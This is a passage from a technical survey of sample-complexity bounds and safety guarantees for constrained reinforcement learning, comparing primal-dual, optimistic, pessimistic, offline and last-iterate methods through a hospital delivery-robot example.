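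The margin has to cover the approximation error as well as the sampling error. Ding and colleagues show that a margin of order $\varepsilon$ can remove the violation in their method, but only if $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is of order $\varepsilon^2$, so that the typical error of the fit is of order $\varepsilon$. A larger error needs a larger margin, which may exceed the slack. With $\gamma=0.9$, a fit error of 0.01 and a slack of $\zeta=0.1$, the floor on the violation is 0.21. This is more than the slack, so no policy could meet a limit lowered by that much.

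### When every policy's value is linear in known features

An algorithm can achieve strict feasibility with far fewer rollouts than $1/\varepsilon^4$ if a simple function class can represent the value of every policy. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in qπ-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) assumes that the reward and cost values of every action, under every policy, are linear in $d$ known features to within an error $\omega$. This assumption is more general than Liu, Yang and Vaswani's, which requires the transition probabilities themselves to be linear.

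The algorithm of Tian and colleagues keeps a core set of state-action pairs and estimates values by linear regression on rollouts from these pairs. If a rollout reaches a state with an action whose features the core set does not cover, the algorithm stops, adds that pair to the set and collects the missing data. The core set never grows beyond about $d$ pairs. The simulator only has to return to states it has already visited, whereas a full generative model can start from any state.

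This algorithm needs fewer rollouts than NPG-PD because it reuses them. Natural policy gradient changes the policy gradually, so rollouts from a slightly older policy remain useful if the algorithm weights each one by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy. About $1/\varepsilon$ updates can share one batch before the weights get too large, so the $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates need $1/\varepsilon$ batches. Each batch has about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts per core pair, which makes $1/\varepsilon^3$ per pair in total. Ignoring constants, that is a million at $\varepsilon=0.01$, compared with a hundred million for NPG-PD.

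With a safety margin of order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, Tian and colleagues prove strict feasibility, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a mixture policy. The number of simulator queries is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^{14}\varepsilon^3\zeta^6},$$

leaving out logarithms. With 50 features, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\zeta=1$, this gives $2\times10^{18}$ queries. The bound of Liu, Yang and Vaswani for linear transition probabilities gives $10^{10}$ with the same numbers, so the more general assumption has a high price, at least in the proofs.

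The result also requires $\omega$ to be at most about $\varepsilon\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^3/(1+\sqrt d)$, which in the same example means the linear model must be accurate to within 0.00006 on a scale from 0 to 10. If it is less accurate, only the theorem for relaxed feasibility applies, and its bounds on the reward gap and the violation cannot fall below order $\sqrt d\,\omega/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta)$. This lower limit is about 7 for $\omega=0.01$.

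The table lists these bounds by date, without constants and logarithms. Mondal and Aggarwal list the figures for the 2020 analysis, CRPO, and conservative NPG-PD. They also list $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples for NPG-PD with a softmax table, but that figure matches the number of updates in the 2023 paper, where the method needs $1/\varepsilon^4$ rollouts.

| Year | Method | Data needed | Guaranteed limit on the violation |
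|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | NPG-PD, first analysis | $1/((1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^6)$ | $\varepsilon$ plus a floor |
| 2021 | CRPO, table of states | $1/((1-\gamma)^7\varepsilon^4)$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| 2021 | CRPO, neural network | $1/((1-\gamma)^{13}\varepsilon^6)$ | $\varepsilon$ plus a floor |
| 2023 | NPG-PD, second analysis | $1/\varepsilon^4$ rollouts | $\varepsilon$ plus a floor |
| 2023 | Conservative NPG-PD | $1/((1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^4)$ | zero, if the margin covers the floor |
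| 2024 | PD-ANPG | $1/((1-\gamma)^7\varepsilon^2)$ | $\varepsilon$ plus a floor, averaged over training runs |
| 2024 | Linear action values | $d^2/((1-\gamma)^{14}\varepsilon^3\zeta^6)$ | zero, if $\omega$ is small enough |

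## Proofs for learning by acting and from fixed datasets

In online learning, an agent learns by acting in its real environment instead of a simulator. The agent must reach a state before it can learn about that state. A proof about its final policy does not cover any harm the agent does while learning.

### Four kinds of safety guarantee

Suppose the robot learns for 100 shifts. It takes the lobby in 50 of them, averaging 0.5 collisions per shift, and the corridor in the other 50, averaging 0.1. The limit is 0.3. The policy it follows in episode $k$ is $\pi_k$, and $[x]_+$ is defined as before.

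| Guarantee | Quantity or condition | The robot's 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe final policy | $V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b$ | met, if the hospital deploys an even mixture |
| Net violation | $\big[\sum_k (V_c^{\pi_k}-b)\big]_+$ | 0 |
| Positive violation | $\sum_k [V_c^{\pi_k}-b]_+$ | 10 collisions |
| Safety in every episode | $V_c^{\pi_k}\le b$ for every $k$ | broken in 50 shifts |

Net violation lets a safe shift cancel an unsafe one, so it can be low even if the robot hit a visitor during one of the 50 lobby shifts. It suits proofs about mixture policies because the expected cost of a mixture is the average of its policies' expected costs.

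Liu, Li and Yang credit *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) with the stricter count that adds up only positive violations. That paper's bound on the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but it does grow. If a total grows as $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes and is 100 after 10,000 episodes, it reaches 1,000 after a million, even though the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

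Requiring safety in every episode is stricter still, though it limits only expected cost. Some papers go further and limit the cost of each step. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, argue that this can be too strict. For example, a drone can briefly draw a lot of power without harm, as long as it doesn't empty its battery.

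### Exploring with optimistic estimates

Liu, Li and Yang bound the number of episodes needed to learn a good final policy, allowing constraint violations during learning. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the robot's own trips and runs the usual primal-dual loop on the estimated CMDP before each episode. It adds a bonus that sends the robot to places it has rarely visited.

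For each state, action and step of the episode, the bonus is roughly

$$\beta_h(s,a)=51\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2L}{N}}+60\,\frac{HL}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of visits used in the current estimate, $\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the value of the next state, and $L$ is a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem and on $\delta$. The algorithm adds the bonus to the reward and subtracts a similar one from the cost. A corner of the hospital that the robot has hardly seen therefore looks both rewarding and harmless, so the robot goes there. If the corner is full of visitors, it looks worse as data arrive, and the robot stops going.

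Optimism about cost also keeps the estimated problem solvable. With high probability, the estimated cost of the best permitted policy is no higher than its true cost, and sampling errors therefore don't make that policy look forbidden. But before the first episode, every policy has the highest possible estimated reward and an estimated cost of zero, so nothing steers the robot away from the stairs.

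The constants in the bonus are large. With 20 states, five actions, ten steps, $\delta=0.05$ and $\sigma=1$, the bonus stays above 1, a tenth of the range of values, until $N$ passes 100,000. Anyone who used the algorithm in practice would probably shrink the bonus, and the proof would then no longer apply.

### Updating the model when visit counts double

The algorithm re-estimates the transition probabilities for a state-action pair at a given step only when its visit count there has doubled. Each new estimate uses only the visits since the last update. For example, when the count goes from 64 to 128, the new estimate uses the latest 64 visits.

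Throwing away half the data makes the proof possible. The learner chooses and evaluates each policy with the same data, so the proof has to cover every sequence of estimates that could have arisen. With doubling, each pair at each step gets at most about $\log_2K$ updates. Over 400,000 episodes, that is about 19 updates instead of up to 400,000, which leaves far fewer sequences to cover.

A cost limit creates a further difficulty. In an ordinary MDP, the learner works backwards from the end of the episode, so its plan for steps 6 to 10 depends only on data from those steps, and not on the data used to evaluate step 5. With a limit on the cost of the whole episode, the plan also depends on data from earlier steps, because the cost allowed from step 6 onwards depends on the estimated cost of steps 1 to 5.

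Liu, Li and Yang use the Lagrange multiplier to restore the separation. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the learner maximises $r-\lambda c$, an unconstrained problem that it can solve by working backwards from the last step. They round $\lambda$ to a grid, as Vaswani and colleagues do in the simulator setting, and their proof covers every value on the grid.

### Where the two bounds come from

Over $K$ episodes, the estimation error adds up to at most about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, in reward and in cost alike. The average error per episode is then $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$. Under relaxed feasibility this only has to fall to about $\varepsilon$, which takes

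$$K\approx\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the limit by $\Delta=\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. The size of this margin follows from what it costs in reward. As in the example with actions A and B, the learner can meet the tighter limit by giving the lowest-cost policy a weight of $\Delta/\zeta$. That policy earns at most $H$ less than the best one, so the mixture loses at most $\Delta H/\zeta=\varepsilon/2$. The average estimation error now has to fall below $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and substituting $\Delta$ gives, up to a constant,

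$$K\approx\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

With $SA=100$, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\zeta=1$, the formulas give 400,000 episodes for relaxed feasibility and 40 million for strict feasibility, without constants and logarithms.

The "zero violation" in the strict theorem belongs to the returned mixture. Leaving out optimisation error as well, the bound on net violation after $k$ episodes is

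$$\sqrt{SAH^3k}-k\Delta.$$

The bound on total excess cost rises at first, because early estimates are poor, and falls later, because the margin pushes the robot's cost below the limit. With $\Delta=0.025$, as in the example, the bound peaks at one million after 40 million episodes and returns to zero after 160 million. A real run may have far less excess cost, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The early unsafe policies also stay in the mixture, where the later cautious ones offset them.

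### Why the bounds match the lower bounds

Earlier work shows that an agent learning an ordinary MDP by acting can need on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The same holds for CMDPs under relaxed feasibility, because they include ordinary MDPs as a special case.

For strict feasibility, Liu, Li and Yang use the lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues proved for learning with a simulator. The bound also applies to online learning, because a simulator can generate everything an acting agent would see, one step at a time. If an online algorithm needed fewer samples than the bound, a learner with a simulator could run that algorithm and contradict the bound.

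The unit conversion is less fully worked out than this argument. The simulator bound is measured in transitions for discounted problems, and Liu, Li and Yang state its episodic form, $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, without deriving it. Their own bound is measured in episodes, so in transitions it is larger by a factor of $H$. This factor probably arises because the transition probabilities change at every step, as it does under relaxed feasibility, but Liu, Li and Yang don't prove a separate lower bound for strict feasibility in that setting.

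### An exact value among the inputs

Liu, Li and Yang write in their discussion of related work that they build on the assumption of a known safe policy and its true cost value, but their problem statement, algorithm and theorems contain no such policy. They do assume that the reward and cost of each step are known, an assumption they describe as easy to relax. They also assume that the slack $\zeta$ is known, and the algorithm takes it as an input.

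The strict theorem uses $\zeta$ to set both the margin and the ceiling on $\lambda$. Since $\zeta$ is the limit minus the lowest cost value that any policy can reach, a user who knows $\zeta$ also knows that lowest value exactly. The strict theorem's proof estimates everything else from data. The relaxed theorem doesn't need $\zeta$, because its settings depend only on $H$ and $\varepsilon$.

The proof still seems to work if the guess is too low, but training takes longer. If the hospital enters 0.1 when the true slack is 0.2, the margin is half as large and training takes four times as many episodes. If the guess is much too high, the ceiling on $\lambda$ may be too low for the penalty on collisions to outweigh the extra parcels, in which case the bound on violation no longer holds.

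### Pessimism about cost, and a safe policy to start from

To stay within the limit from the first shift, the learner has to reverse the sign of the cost bonus. Before each episode it looks for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass a pessimistic check:

$$\max_\pi\ \big(\text{estimated reward}+\text{bonus}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{estimated cost}+\text{bonus}\le b.$$

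As long as the bonus is at least as large as the estimation error, every policy that passes the check is safe. The optimistic reward still leads the robot to explore unfamiliar places, but only with policies that pass the check.

With no data, however, the bonus is so large that no policy passes. So these methods assume the user supplies a baseline policy known to be safe, with a known slack $\xi$ below the limit. The baseline might be a slow, rule-based controller that someone has already tested. For the hospital robot, it is the corridor route, with $\xi=0.2$. The robot follows the baseline until it has enough data for other policies to pass.

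If the robot follows the baseline for too long, it earns little reward and learns nothing about the lobby. Kitamura and colleagues have the learner run the baseline only while the uncertainty about the baseline's cost exceeds $\xi/2$. They first analyse this rule in a problem with a single decision, and they prove that the number of baseline runs grows only as $(\log K)/\xi^2$.

After that, something riskier than the baseline always passes the check. Let $w_0$ be the uncertainty about the baseline's cost and $w_*$ the uncertainty about the cost of the best policy. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability

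$$\alpha=\frac{\xi-2w_0}{(\xi-2w_0)+2w_*}$$

is certain to pass, if the uncertainties are valid. With $\xi=0.2$, $w_0=0.05$ and $w_*=0.45$, $\alpha$ is 10%. The best policy takes the lobby half the time, so the robot could go there in one shift out of 20. Once data from those shifts have reduced $w_*$ to 0.05, $\alpha$ rises to 50%. The algorithm never computes this mixture, which serves only to prove that its search has a solution and that exploration can keep expanding.

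The check can also exclude the best policy for a long time, leaving only mixtures of it with other policies. Kitamura and colleagues compensate with a larger reward bonus, which introduces a factor of $1/\xi$ into their bounds. In their single-decision problem, with $\xi=0.2$ and the relevant scale set to 1, the reward bonus is 11 times the cost bonus.

### What safety in every episode adds to the data

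For a table of states, *DOPE* combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost and keeps every episode within the limit, with high probability. The user must supply a safe policy and its true cost value. Its regret, the total reward lost relative to the best permitted policy, is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{S^2AH^6K}}{\xi}.$$

Kitamura and colleagues quote a bound by Yu and colleagues with the same kind of guarantee and $H^5$ in place of $H^6$. Dividing by $K$ and solving for an average loss of $\varepsilon$ turns it into

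$$\frac{S^2AH^5}{\varepsilon^2\xi^2}\ \text{episodes},$$

apart from a term that does not grow with $K$. If the baseline has as much slack as any policy can have, so that $\xi=\zeta$, this is just $S$ times the strict bound of Liu, Li and Yang. With 20 states, that means 800 million episodes, all of them safe, against 40 million in which the robot may violate the limit.

Some of this difference may come from the analysis. Liu, Li and Yang trace the extra factor in *DOPE* to a step that sums the absolute errors in all $S$ next-state probabilities, as if every error changed the value in the same direction. Their technique avoids that step for optimistic estimates. Kitamura and colleagues list another open question, whether the factor of $1/\xi$ has to multiply $\sqrt K$ at all. The lower bound they cite, for problems with a single decision, is only the larger of $\sqrt{AK}$ and $1/\xi^2$.

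The tabular methods are impractical for large problems because they solve a linear program whose size grows with the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues extend episode-wise safety to linear CMDPs, in which $d$ known features describe the environment. An earlier method for such problems needed about $K^H$ computing steps, or $10^{30}$ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps, and it allowed violations. Their method uses a softmax policy with one adjustable parameter, set by bisection, that controls the balance between optimism and pessimism. Its computing time does not depend on the number of states.

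The user must again supply a safe policy. Kitamura and colleagues take $\xi$ as known for simplicity and note that the learner can estimate it by running that policy. The regret is at most of order $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}/\xi$, plus a term that does not grow with $K$. With 50 features and ten steps, this is smaller than the bound of Yu and colleagues only if $S^2A$ is above about $3\times10^{11}$. For a robot with 100,000 states and five actions, $S^2A$ is only $5\times10^{10}$, so the proven gain is mainly in computing time. The guarantee also requires far more data than any hospital could collect.

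### A coin toss that keeps every policy safe

A robot may have to balance several rewards, such as deliveries and battery life, while staying within a cost limit. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first sample-efficient algorithms for this problem that keep every policy they run within the limit. The user states how much each objective matters, and the algorithm measures each objective against the best value a safe policy could achieve for it. After $T$ rounds, the gap to the best compromise is of order $1/\sqrt T$.

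The algorithm first uses optimistic cost estimates to choose an exploratory policy, which may be unsafe. It then calculates a pessimistic bound $u$ on that policy's cost. At the start of the episode, it tosses a weighted coin between the exploratory policy and a known safe policy with cost $c_0$. If $u$ is above the limit, the safe policy gets probability

$$\psi=\frac{u-b}{u-c_0}.$$

Suppose the exploratory policy could average up to 0.9 collisions. With $b=0.3$ and $c_0=0.1$, the robot takes the safe route with probability 0.75. Its expected number of collisions is then at most $0.75\times0.1+0.25\times0.9=0.3$, which equals the limit.

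The theorem treats the coin toss as part of the policy, so every policy the algorithm runs counts as safe. But the robot follows the route chosen by the toss for the whole shift, and in one shift out of four that route may average 0.9 collisions. At the start, the exploratory policy picks actions at random. If a shift has ten steps and each can cost up to 1, the coin selects this policy about once in 50 shifts. To rule out whole shifts of random driving, a hospital would need a stricter constraint. Li, Shu and colleagues also cover limits on the expected cost at a particular step, but the coin toss works the same way there.

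The calculation depends on the true cost of the safe policy. If the hospital enters 0.1 but the corridor averages 0.2, the expected cost in the example can reach 0.375. Li, Shu and colleagues therefore add a version that first runs the safe policy until it has a reliable upper bound on its cost. This keeps every episode safe but can take a long time. With ten steps per shift, a slack of 0.2, a million rounds in total and $\delta=0.05$, their bound on the length of this phase is about 360,000 shifts.

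In a third version, the user knows no safe policy, so the algorithm has to find one by trial and may violate the limit while it searches. Li, Shu and colleagues describe the total violation as constant, meaning it doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it can still be very large. With 20 states, five actions, ten steps and a slack of 0.2, their formula allows about 500 million episodes of this search, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

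The learner also cannot compute the returned policy as Li, Shu and colleagues define it. They average the state-action frequencies of all the policies and convert the result into a single policy, but their formula for those frequencies uses the true transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. A mixture of the same policies has the same expected reward and cost, and the learner can use it without knowing those probabilities.

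### Learning from a log

Li, Shu and colleagues also give an algorithm that explores before the user has chosen between the objectives. It rewards the robot for visiting poorly understood states, stores the data, and later computes a safe policy for any preference without sending the robot out again. A hospital that has only records of human-driven trolleys has less useful data, because nobody chose those trips to help a robot learn.

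How useful such a log is depends on how well it covers the best permitted policy $\pi^*$. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the log in which the driver took action $a$ in state $s$, the coverage constant is

$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Under $\pi^*$, the robot takes the lobby in half of all shifts. If the trolley drivers also took it in half of their shifts, $C^*$ is 1. If they took it in 1% of shifts, $C^*$ is 50, and if they never took it, $C^*$ is infinite. The log does not need to cover bad policies, because the learner only has to identify a good one.

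Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove that with $I$ cost limits, any algorithm can need on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{SA,\,S+I\}\;C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions. The term $S+I$ is also the largest number of state-action pairs that an optimal policy needs in the linear program. Their algorithm, DPDL, guarantees zero violation and needs only about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data as this lower bound. With 20 states, five actions, one limit, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $C^*=50$, the lower bound is about 4 million transitions and DPDL's requirement is about 42 million, without constants and logarithms.

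Neither formula includes the slack $\zeta$, but the number of samples needed for zero violation must depend on it. A learner with a simulator could generate a log that covers every pair equally and run DPDL on it, so Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound for the strict case applies here too. The comparison therefore makes sense only when the slack is a fixed share of the range of values, and a tighter limit requires more data.

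Adding data doesn't help if all of it comes from the corridor. Suppose a log of 10,000 shifts contains 100 lobby shifts, and the hospital adds 90,000 corridor shifts. The log becomes ten times larger, but the lobby's share falls to 0.1%, so $C^*$ rises from 50 to 500. The bound then requires ten times as many transitions, which cancels the increase. The learner still has only 100 lobby shifts from which to estimate the lobby's collision rate.

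If the log contains no lobby shifts, a better algorithm cannot make up for the missing data. Two hospitals could have identical logs even though the lobby averages 0.1 collisions in the first and 0.9 in the second. Given the same log, any algorithm returns the same policy, or the same distribution over policies, for both hospitals. A policy that often uses the lobby exceeds the collision limit in the second hospital, while one that avoids the lobby delivers fewer parcels than it safely could in the first.

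A pessimistic algorithm accepts losing the parcels, which is right when the cost limit is strict. It still needs one policy that can be shown to be safe from the log. The drivers' own behaviour can serve as that policy if their average cost was below the limit, because that average can be calculated directly from the log.

Careful drivers make this problem worse if they avoided the lobby when it was crowded, because the log then has the least data about the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm. The hospital also cannot calculate $C^*$ from the log alone, because it depends on $\pi^*$, which is still unknown. To fill the gap, someone has to drive a trolley through the crowded lobby, or build a simulator and justify its accuracy there.

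## Guarantees for an average of policies and for the one deployed

Suppose the last four policies that a training run produces for the hospital robot cause 0.50, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.15 collisions per shift. Their mean is 0.30, which equals the limit, so the run satisfies a theorem about the mixture policy even though two of the four policies exceed the limit. A hospital that installs only the final policy gets 0.15 collisions and 6.5 parcels per shift. If training had stopped one round earlier, the hospital would have got 0.45 collisions and 9.5 parcels.

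To use the mixture as the theorem defines it, the hospital has to draw one of the policies at random at the start of every shift. If it draws once and keeps the result for a year, there is an even chance that the robot exceeds the limit all year. The hospital also has to store every policy, which takes about 40 gigabytes after 10,000 updates of a network with a million parameters. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that averaging the parameters instead doesn't work, because the mixture's guarantee does not apply to the resulting policy. Averaging state-action frequencies works, but only for a small table with known transition probabilities.

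So users of primal-dual methods generally deploy the last iterate, as *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) observes, and give up the guarantee. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) argues that the algorithms do swing between safe and unsafe policies, so the last policy may be unsafe in practice. The proofs let safe rounds cancel unsafe ones because of this behavior, not merely because they are too weak to show that the last policy is safe.

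### Why the policies oscillate

In their October 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues show the swings in a two-armed bandit, a problem with one decision and two actions. When the problem is stated with a cost limit, the first arm has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the second has a reward and cost of 0, and the limit is 0.3. The best policy plays the first arm 30% of the time, and the correct Lagrange multiplier is 1. They run NPG-PD for 1,000 rounds with the step sizes from its theorem, so the guarantee for the average applies.

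With these step sizes, each round multiplies the odds of the first arm by $\exp(1.39(1-\lambda))$ and raises $\lambda$ by 0.063 times the excess cost. Starting from an even split and $\lambda=0$, the policy soon plays the first arm almost always, and $\lambda$ climbs by about 0.044 per round, passing 1 in round 24. By then the odds are more than 50 million to one, and it takes another 25 rounds to bring them back to even, so the policy spends over 40 rounds at three times the limit.

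Meanwhile $\lambda$ has overshot to about 2.1. The policy swings to the second arm and stays there for about 120 rounds, earning almost nothing, until $\lambda$ falls to zero and the cycle restarts. The average cost over a cycle is about 0.29. But a user who stops after 30 rounds deploys a policy that nearly always plays the first arm, and one who stops after 100 rounds deploys one that nearly always plays the second. The policy passes through the correct 30% only while moving between these extremes. Smaller steps slow the swings but don't make them die out.

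### Adding terms that damp the swings

The usual remedy is to change the Lagrangian. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, a separate paper from the one on NPG-PD, add an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term in $\lambda$:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-b)+\tau\,\mathcal H(\pi)+\frac{\tau}{2}\lambda^2.$$

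Here $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's choices over a whole run. The policy maximises $L_\tau$ and the multiplier minimises it. Their method, RPG-PD, updates both in every round with the same step size $\eta$, and the new update of the multiplier is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{[0,U]}\big[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_t+\eta\,(V_c^{\pi_t}-b)\big].$$

The factor $1-\eta\tau$ shrinks the old multiplier a little before the update adds the new cost. In a problem with one decision, the entropy bonus does the same to the log-odds of each action. This keeps the odds from building up to 50 million to one, so the policy responds sooner when the multiplier changes.

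For the bandit, Lu and colleagues use a related method with both added terms at a strength of 0.01. They choose a policy step so large that it erases the old log-odds completely, which leaves the probability of the first arm at

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-100(1-\lambda))}.$$

If $\lambda$ starts at zero, it takes about 140 rounds to reach 1, and the policy is far over the limit for nearly all of them. After that, the policy settles at playing the first arm 31% of the time.

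The entropy bonus also makes exactly one policy best at each $\lambda$. Without it, every mixture of the two arms would have the same score at the correct $\lambda$. The October method relies on this uniqueness. It discards the policies from training and computes the one to deploy by running a few more policy updates with $\lambda$ fixed at its final value.

### The bias that damping adds

The bandit settles at 31% instead of 30% because the solution of the damped problem is slightly over the limit. If $\lambda$ is positive and below its ceiling, minimising $L_\tau$ over $\lambda$ gives

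$$V_c^\pi-b=\tau\lambda.$$

With $\tau=0.01$ and $\lambda$ close to 1, the excess is 0.01. The robot's multiplier is close to 10, so the same $\tau$ produces an excess of 0.1, which means 0.40 collisions per shift against a limit of 0.30. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.001 brings the average down to 0.31. The hospital can also lower the limit in advance by the expected excess, and Ding and colleagues note that lowering it enough removes the violation for the last policy.

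The entropy bonus distorts the reward too, by an amount proportional to $\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ reduces both biases but weakens the damping. The proofs measure progress by the distance to the solution $(\pi_\tau^*,\lambda_\tau^*)$ of the damped problem,

$$\Phi_t=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^*,\pi_t)+\frac12(\lambda_t-\lambda_\tau^*)^2,$$

where the first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by how often $\pi_\tau^*$ visits each state. With exact values, each round gives

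$$\Phi_{t+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)\,\Phi_t+C\eta^2.$$

The distance falls to about $C\eta/\tau$ and then stays near that level, so the round in which training stops matters much less than it does for NPG-PD.

This inequality also explains why last-iterate rates are slow. The last iterate's reward and cost differ from those of $\pi_\tau^*$ by order $\sqrt{\Phi}$, so an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ requires $\Phi\approx\varepsilon^2$ and hence $\eta\approx\tau\varepsilon^2$. A bias of order $\varepsilon$ requires $\tau\approx\varepsilon$, which makes $\eta\approx\varepsilon^3$. The distance then takes about $1/(\eta\tau)=1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds to shrink, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for the average of NPG-PD's policies.

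Noise is also a problem for a single policy. In the bandit with $\tau=0.01$, an error of 0.01 in the first arm's estimated score raises its share in that round from 31% to 55%. Such errors largely cancel in a mixture, but the error from the last round remains in the deployed policy.

### Rates with exact values

RPG-PD needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations for a table of states. Its proof covers one cost limit and requires every action to keep a minimum probability, because the entropy term has no upper bound as a probability approaches zero. This requirement is awkward for a safety problem because it applies to dangerous actions too. If the minimum is 0.002 and one action drives the robot towards the stairs, the robot must take that action at least once in 500 steps on average. Müller and colleagues removed the minimum and extended the proof to several limits, but their rate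 is slower.

Ding and colleagues' second method, OPG-PD, uses optimistic gradients instead of added terms, so it has no bias. Its error falls by a constant factor per round, but that factor depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues warn that the constants in the rate may be unbounded.

The same group's May 2026 paper takes an older approach from constrained optimisation, the augmented Lagrangian, which penalises violations quadratically:

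$$V_r^\pi-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\big[V_c^\pi-b+\tfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\big]_+^2-\frac{\lambda^2}{\beta^2}\Big).$$

With the robot's Lagrange multiplier at its correct value of 10, the ordinary Lagrangian is 8 for the lobby, the corridor and every mixture of them. With $\beta=10$, the augmented Lagrangian is 8 for the even mixture but 7.8 for either route alone. The even mixture is the right policy and meets the limit exactly, so the penalty makes it the unique best policy without adding bias, but each round contains a harder optimisation problem. The method takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations in total.

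The October paper's method with the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate also runs a full search in each round for the best policy at the current $\lambda$ with an entropy bonus. Lu and colleagues then show that a single policy update per round can replace this search. If $\lambda$ changes slowly, so does the best policy, and one update from the previous policy is enough to follow it. From an arbitrary starting policy, this single-loop version needs about $1/\varepsilon^5$ evaluations.

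A good starting policy improves the rate, because the updates are far more effective near their target. At $\gamma=0.9$, if the log-probabilities are off by 0.01, one update at a fixed price reduces the error to at most $9\times0.01^2=0.0009$. Lu and colleagues therefore first solve the problem for the initial $\lambda$ accurately, which adds only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ evaluations. With $K$ policy updates per round, the total is then about

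$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{\,2+3/2^K}}.$$

One update per round gives $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ evaluations, and two give $1/\varepsilon^{2.75}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, these come to ten million and about 316,000, compared with ten billion for the version without the good start.

Every row of the table assumes a finite set of states, except the one on Mondal and Aggarwal. The exact-value figures follow the comparison by Lu and colleagues. The online figures follow the comparison by Tran and colleagues, which includes only methods that explore an unknown environment. RPG-PD and Mondal and Aggarwal's method also have versions that use rollouts, but those versions don't explore in this way.

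| Method | Gradient evaluations with exact values | Sampled data, in online episodes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | – | one limit; coverage; minimum action probability |
| Müller and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ | episodes of fixed length |
| Mondal and Aggarwal (2026) | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | – | one limit; Fisher non-degeneracy |
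| Lu and colleagues, May | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | – | coverage; inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, October | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | – | good starting policy |
| Tran and colleagues | – | $1/\varepsilon^6$ reusing old data, $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ with fresh batches | a lower bound on the slack |

Coverage means that a run has a positive probability of starting in any state, including the dangerous ones. The October proof doesn't need coverage, but the paper's experiments don't test that advantage because every run starts from a uniformly random state. Lu and colleagues compared their method with five others in two small environments, one with a cliff and one with landmines. Their method converged fastest and without oscillation. They tuned all six methods by grid search and kept only settings whose final policy was at most 0.001 over the limit.

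For policies with fewer parameters than a table, the theorems require a very small approximation error. The May paper requires $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ to be of order $\varepsilon^{16}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is $10^{-16}$, about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The corresponding figures are $10^{-8}$ for RPG-PD, $10^{-6}$ for Mondal and Aggarwal and $10^{-4}$ for the October method. These figures are not strictly comparable. The October paper bounds the largest error over all state-action pairs, while Mondal and Aggarwal's method and RPG-PD rely on how well a fit carries over to the states that the optimal policy visits. Mondal and Aggarwal also assume Fisher non-degeneracy, which fails for log-linear policies, the class covered by the other three results.

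### Learning the last policy from data

Papers quote both $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ and $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ for the algorithm of Müller and colleagues. The first is the number of updates when the algorithm receives exact values, and the second is the number of episodes, at one per update, when it has to learn the environment by acting. The figures apply to different settings, and quoting the first as a sample count would understate the data needed by a factor of $1/\varepsilon^4$, or 10,000 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

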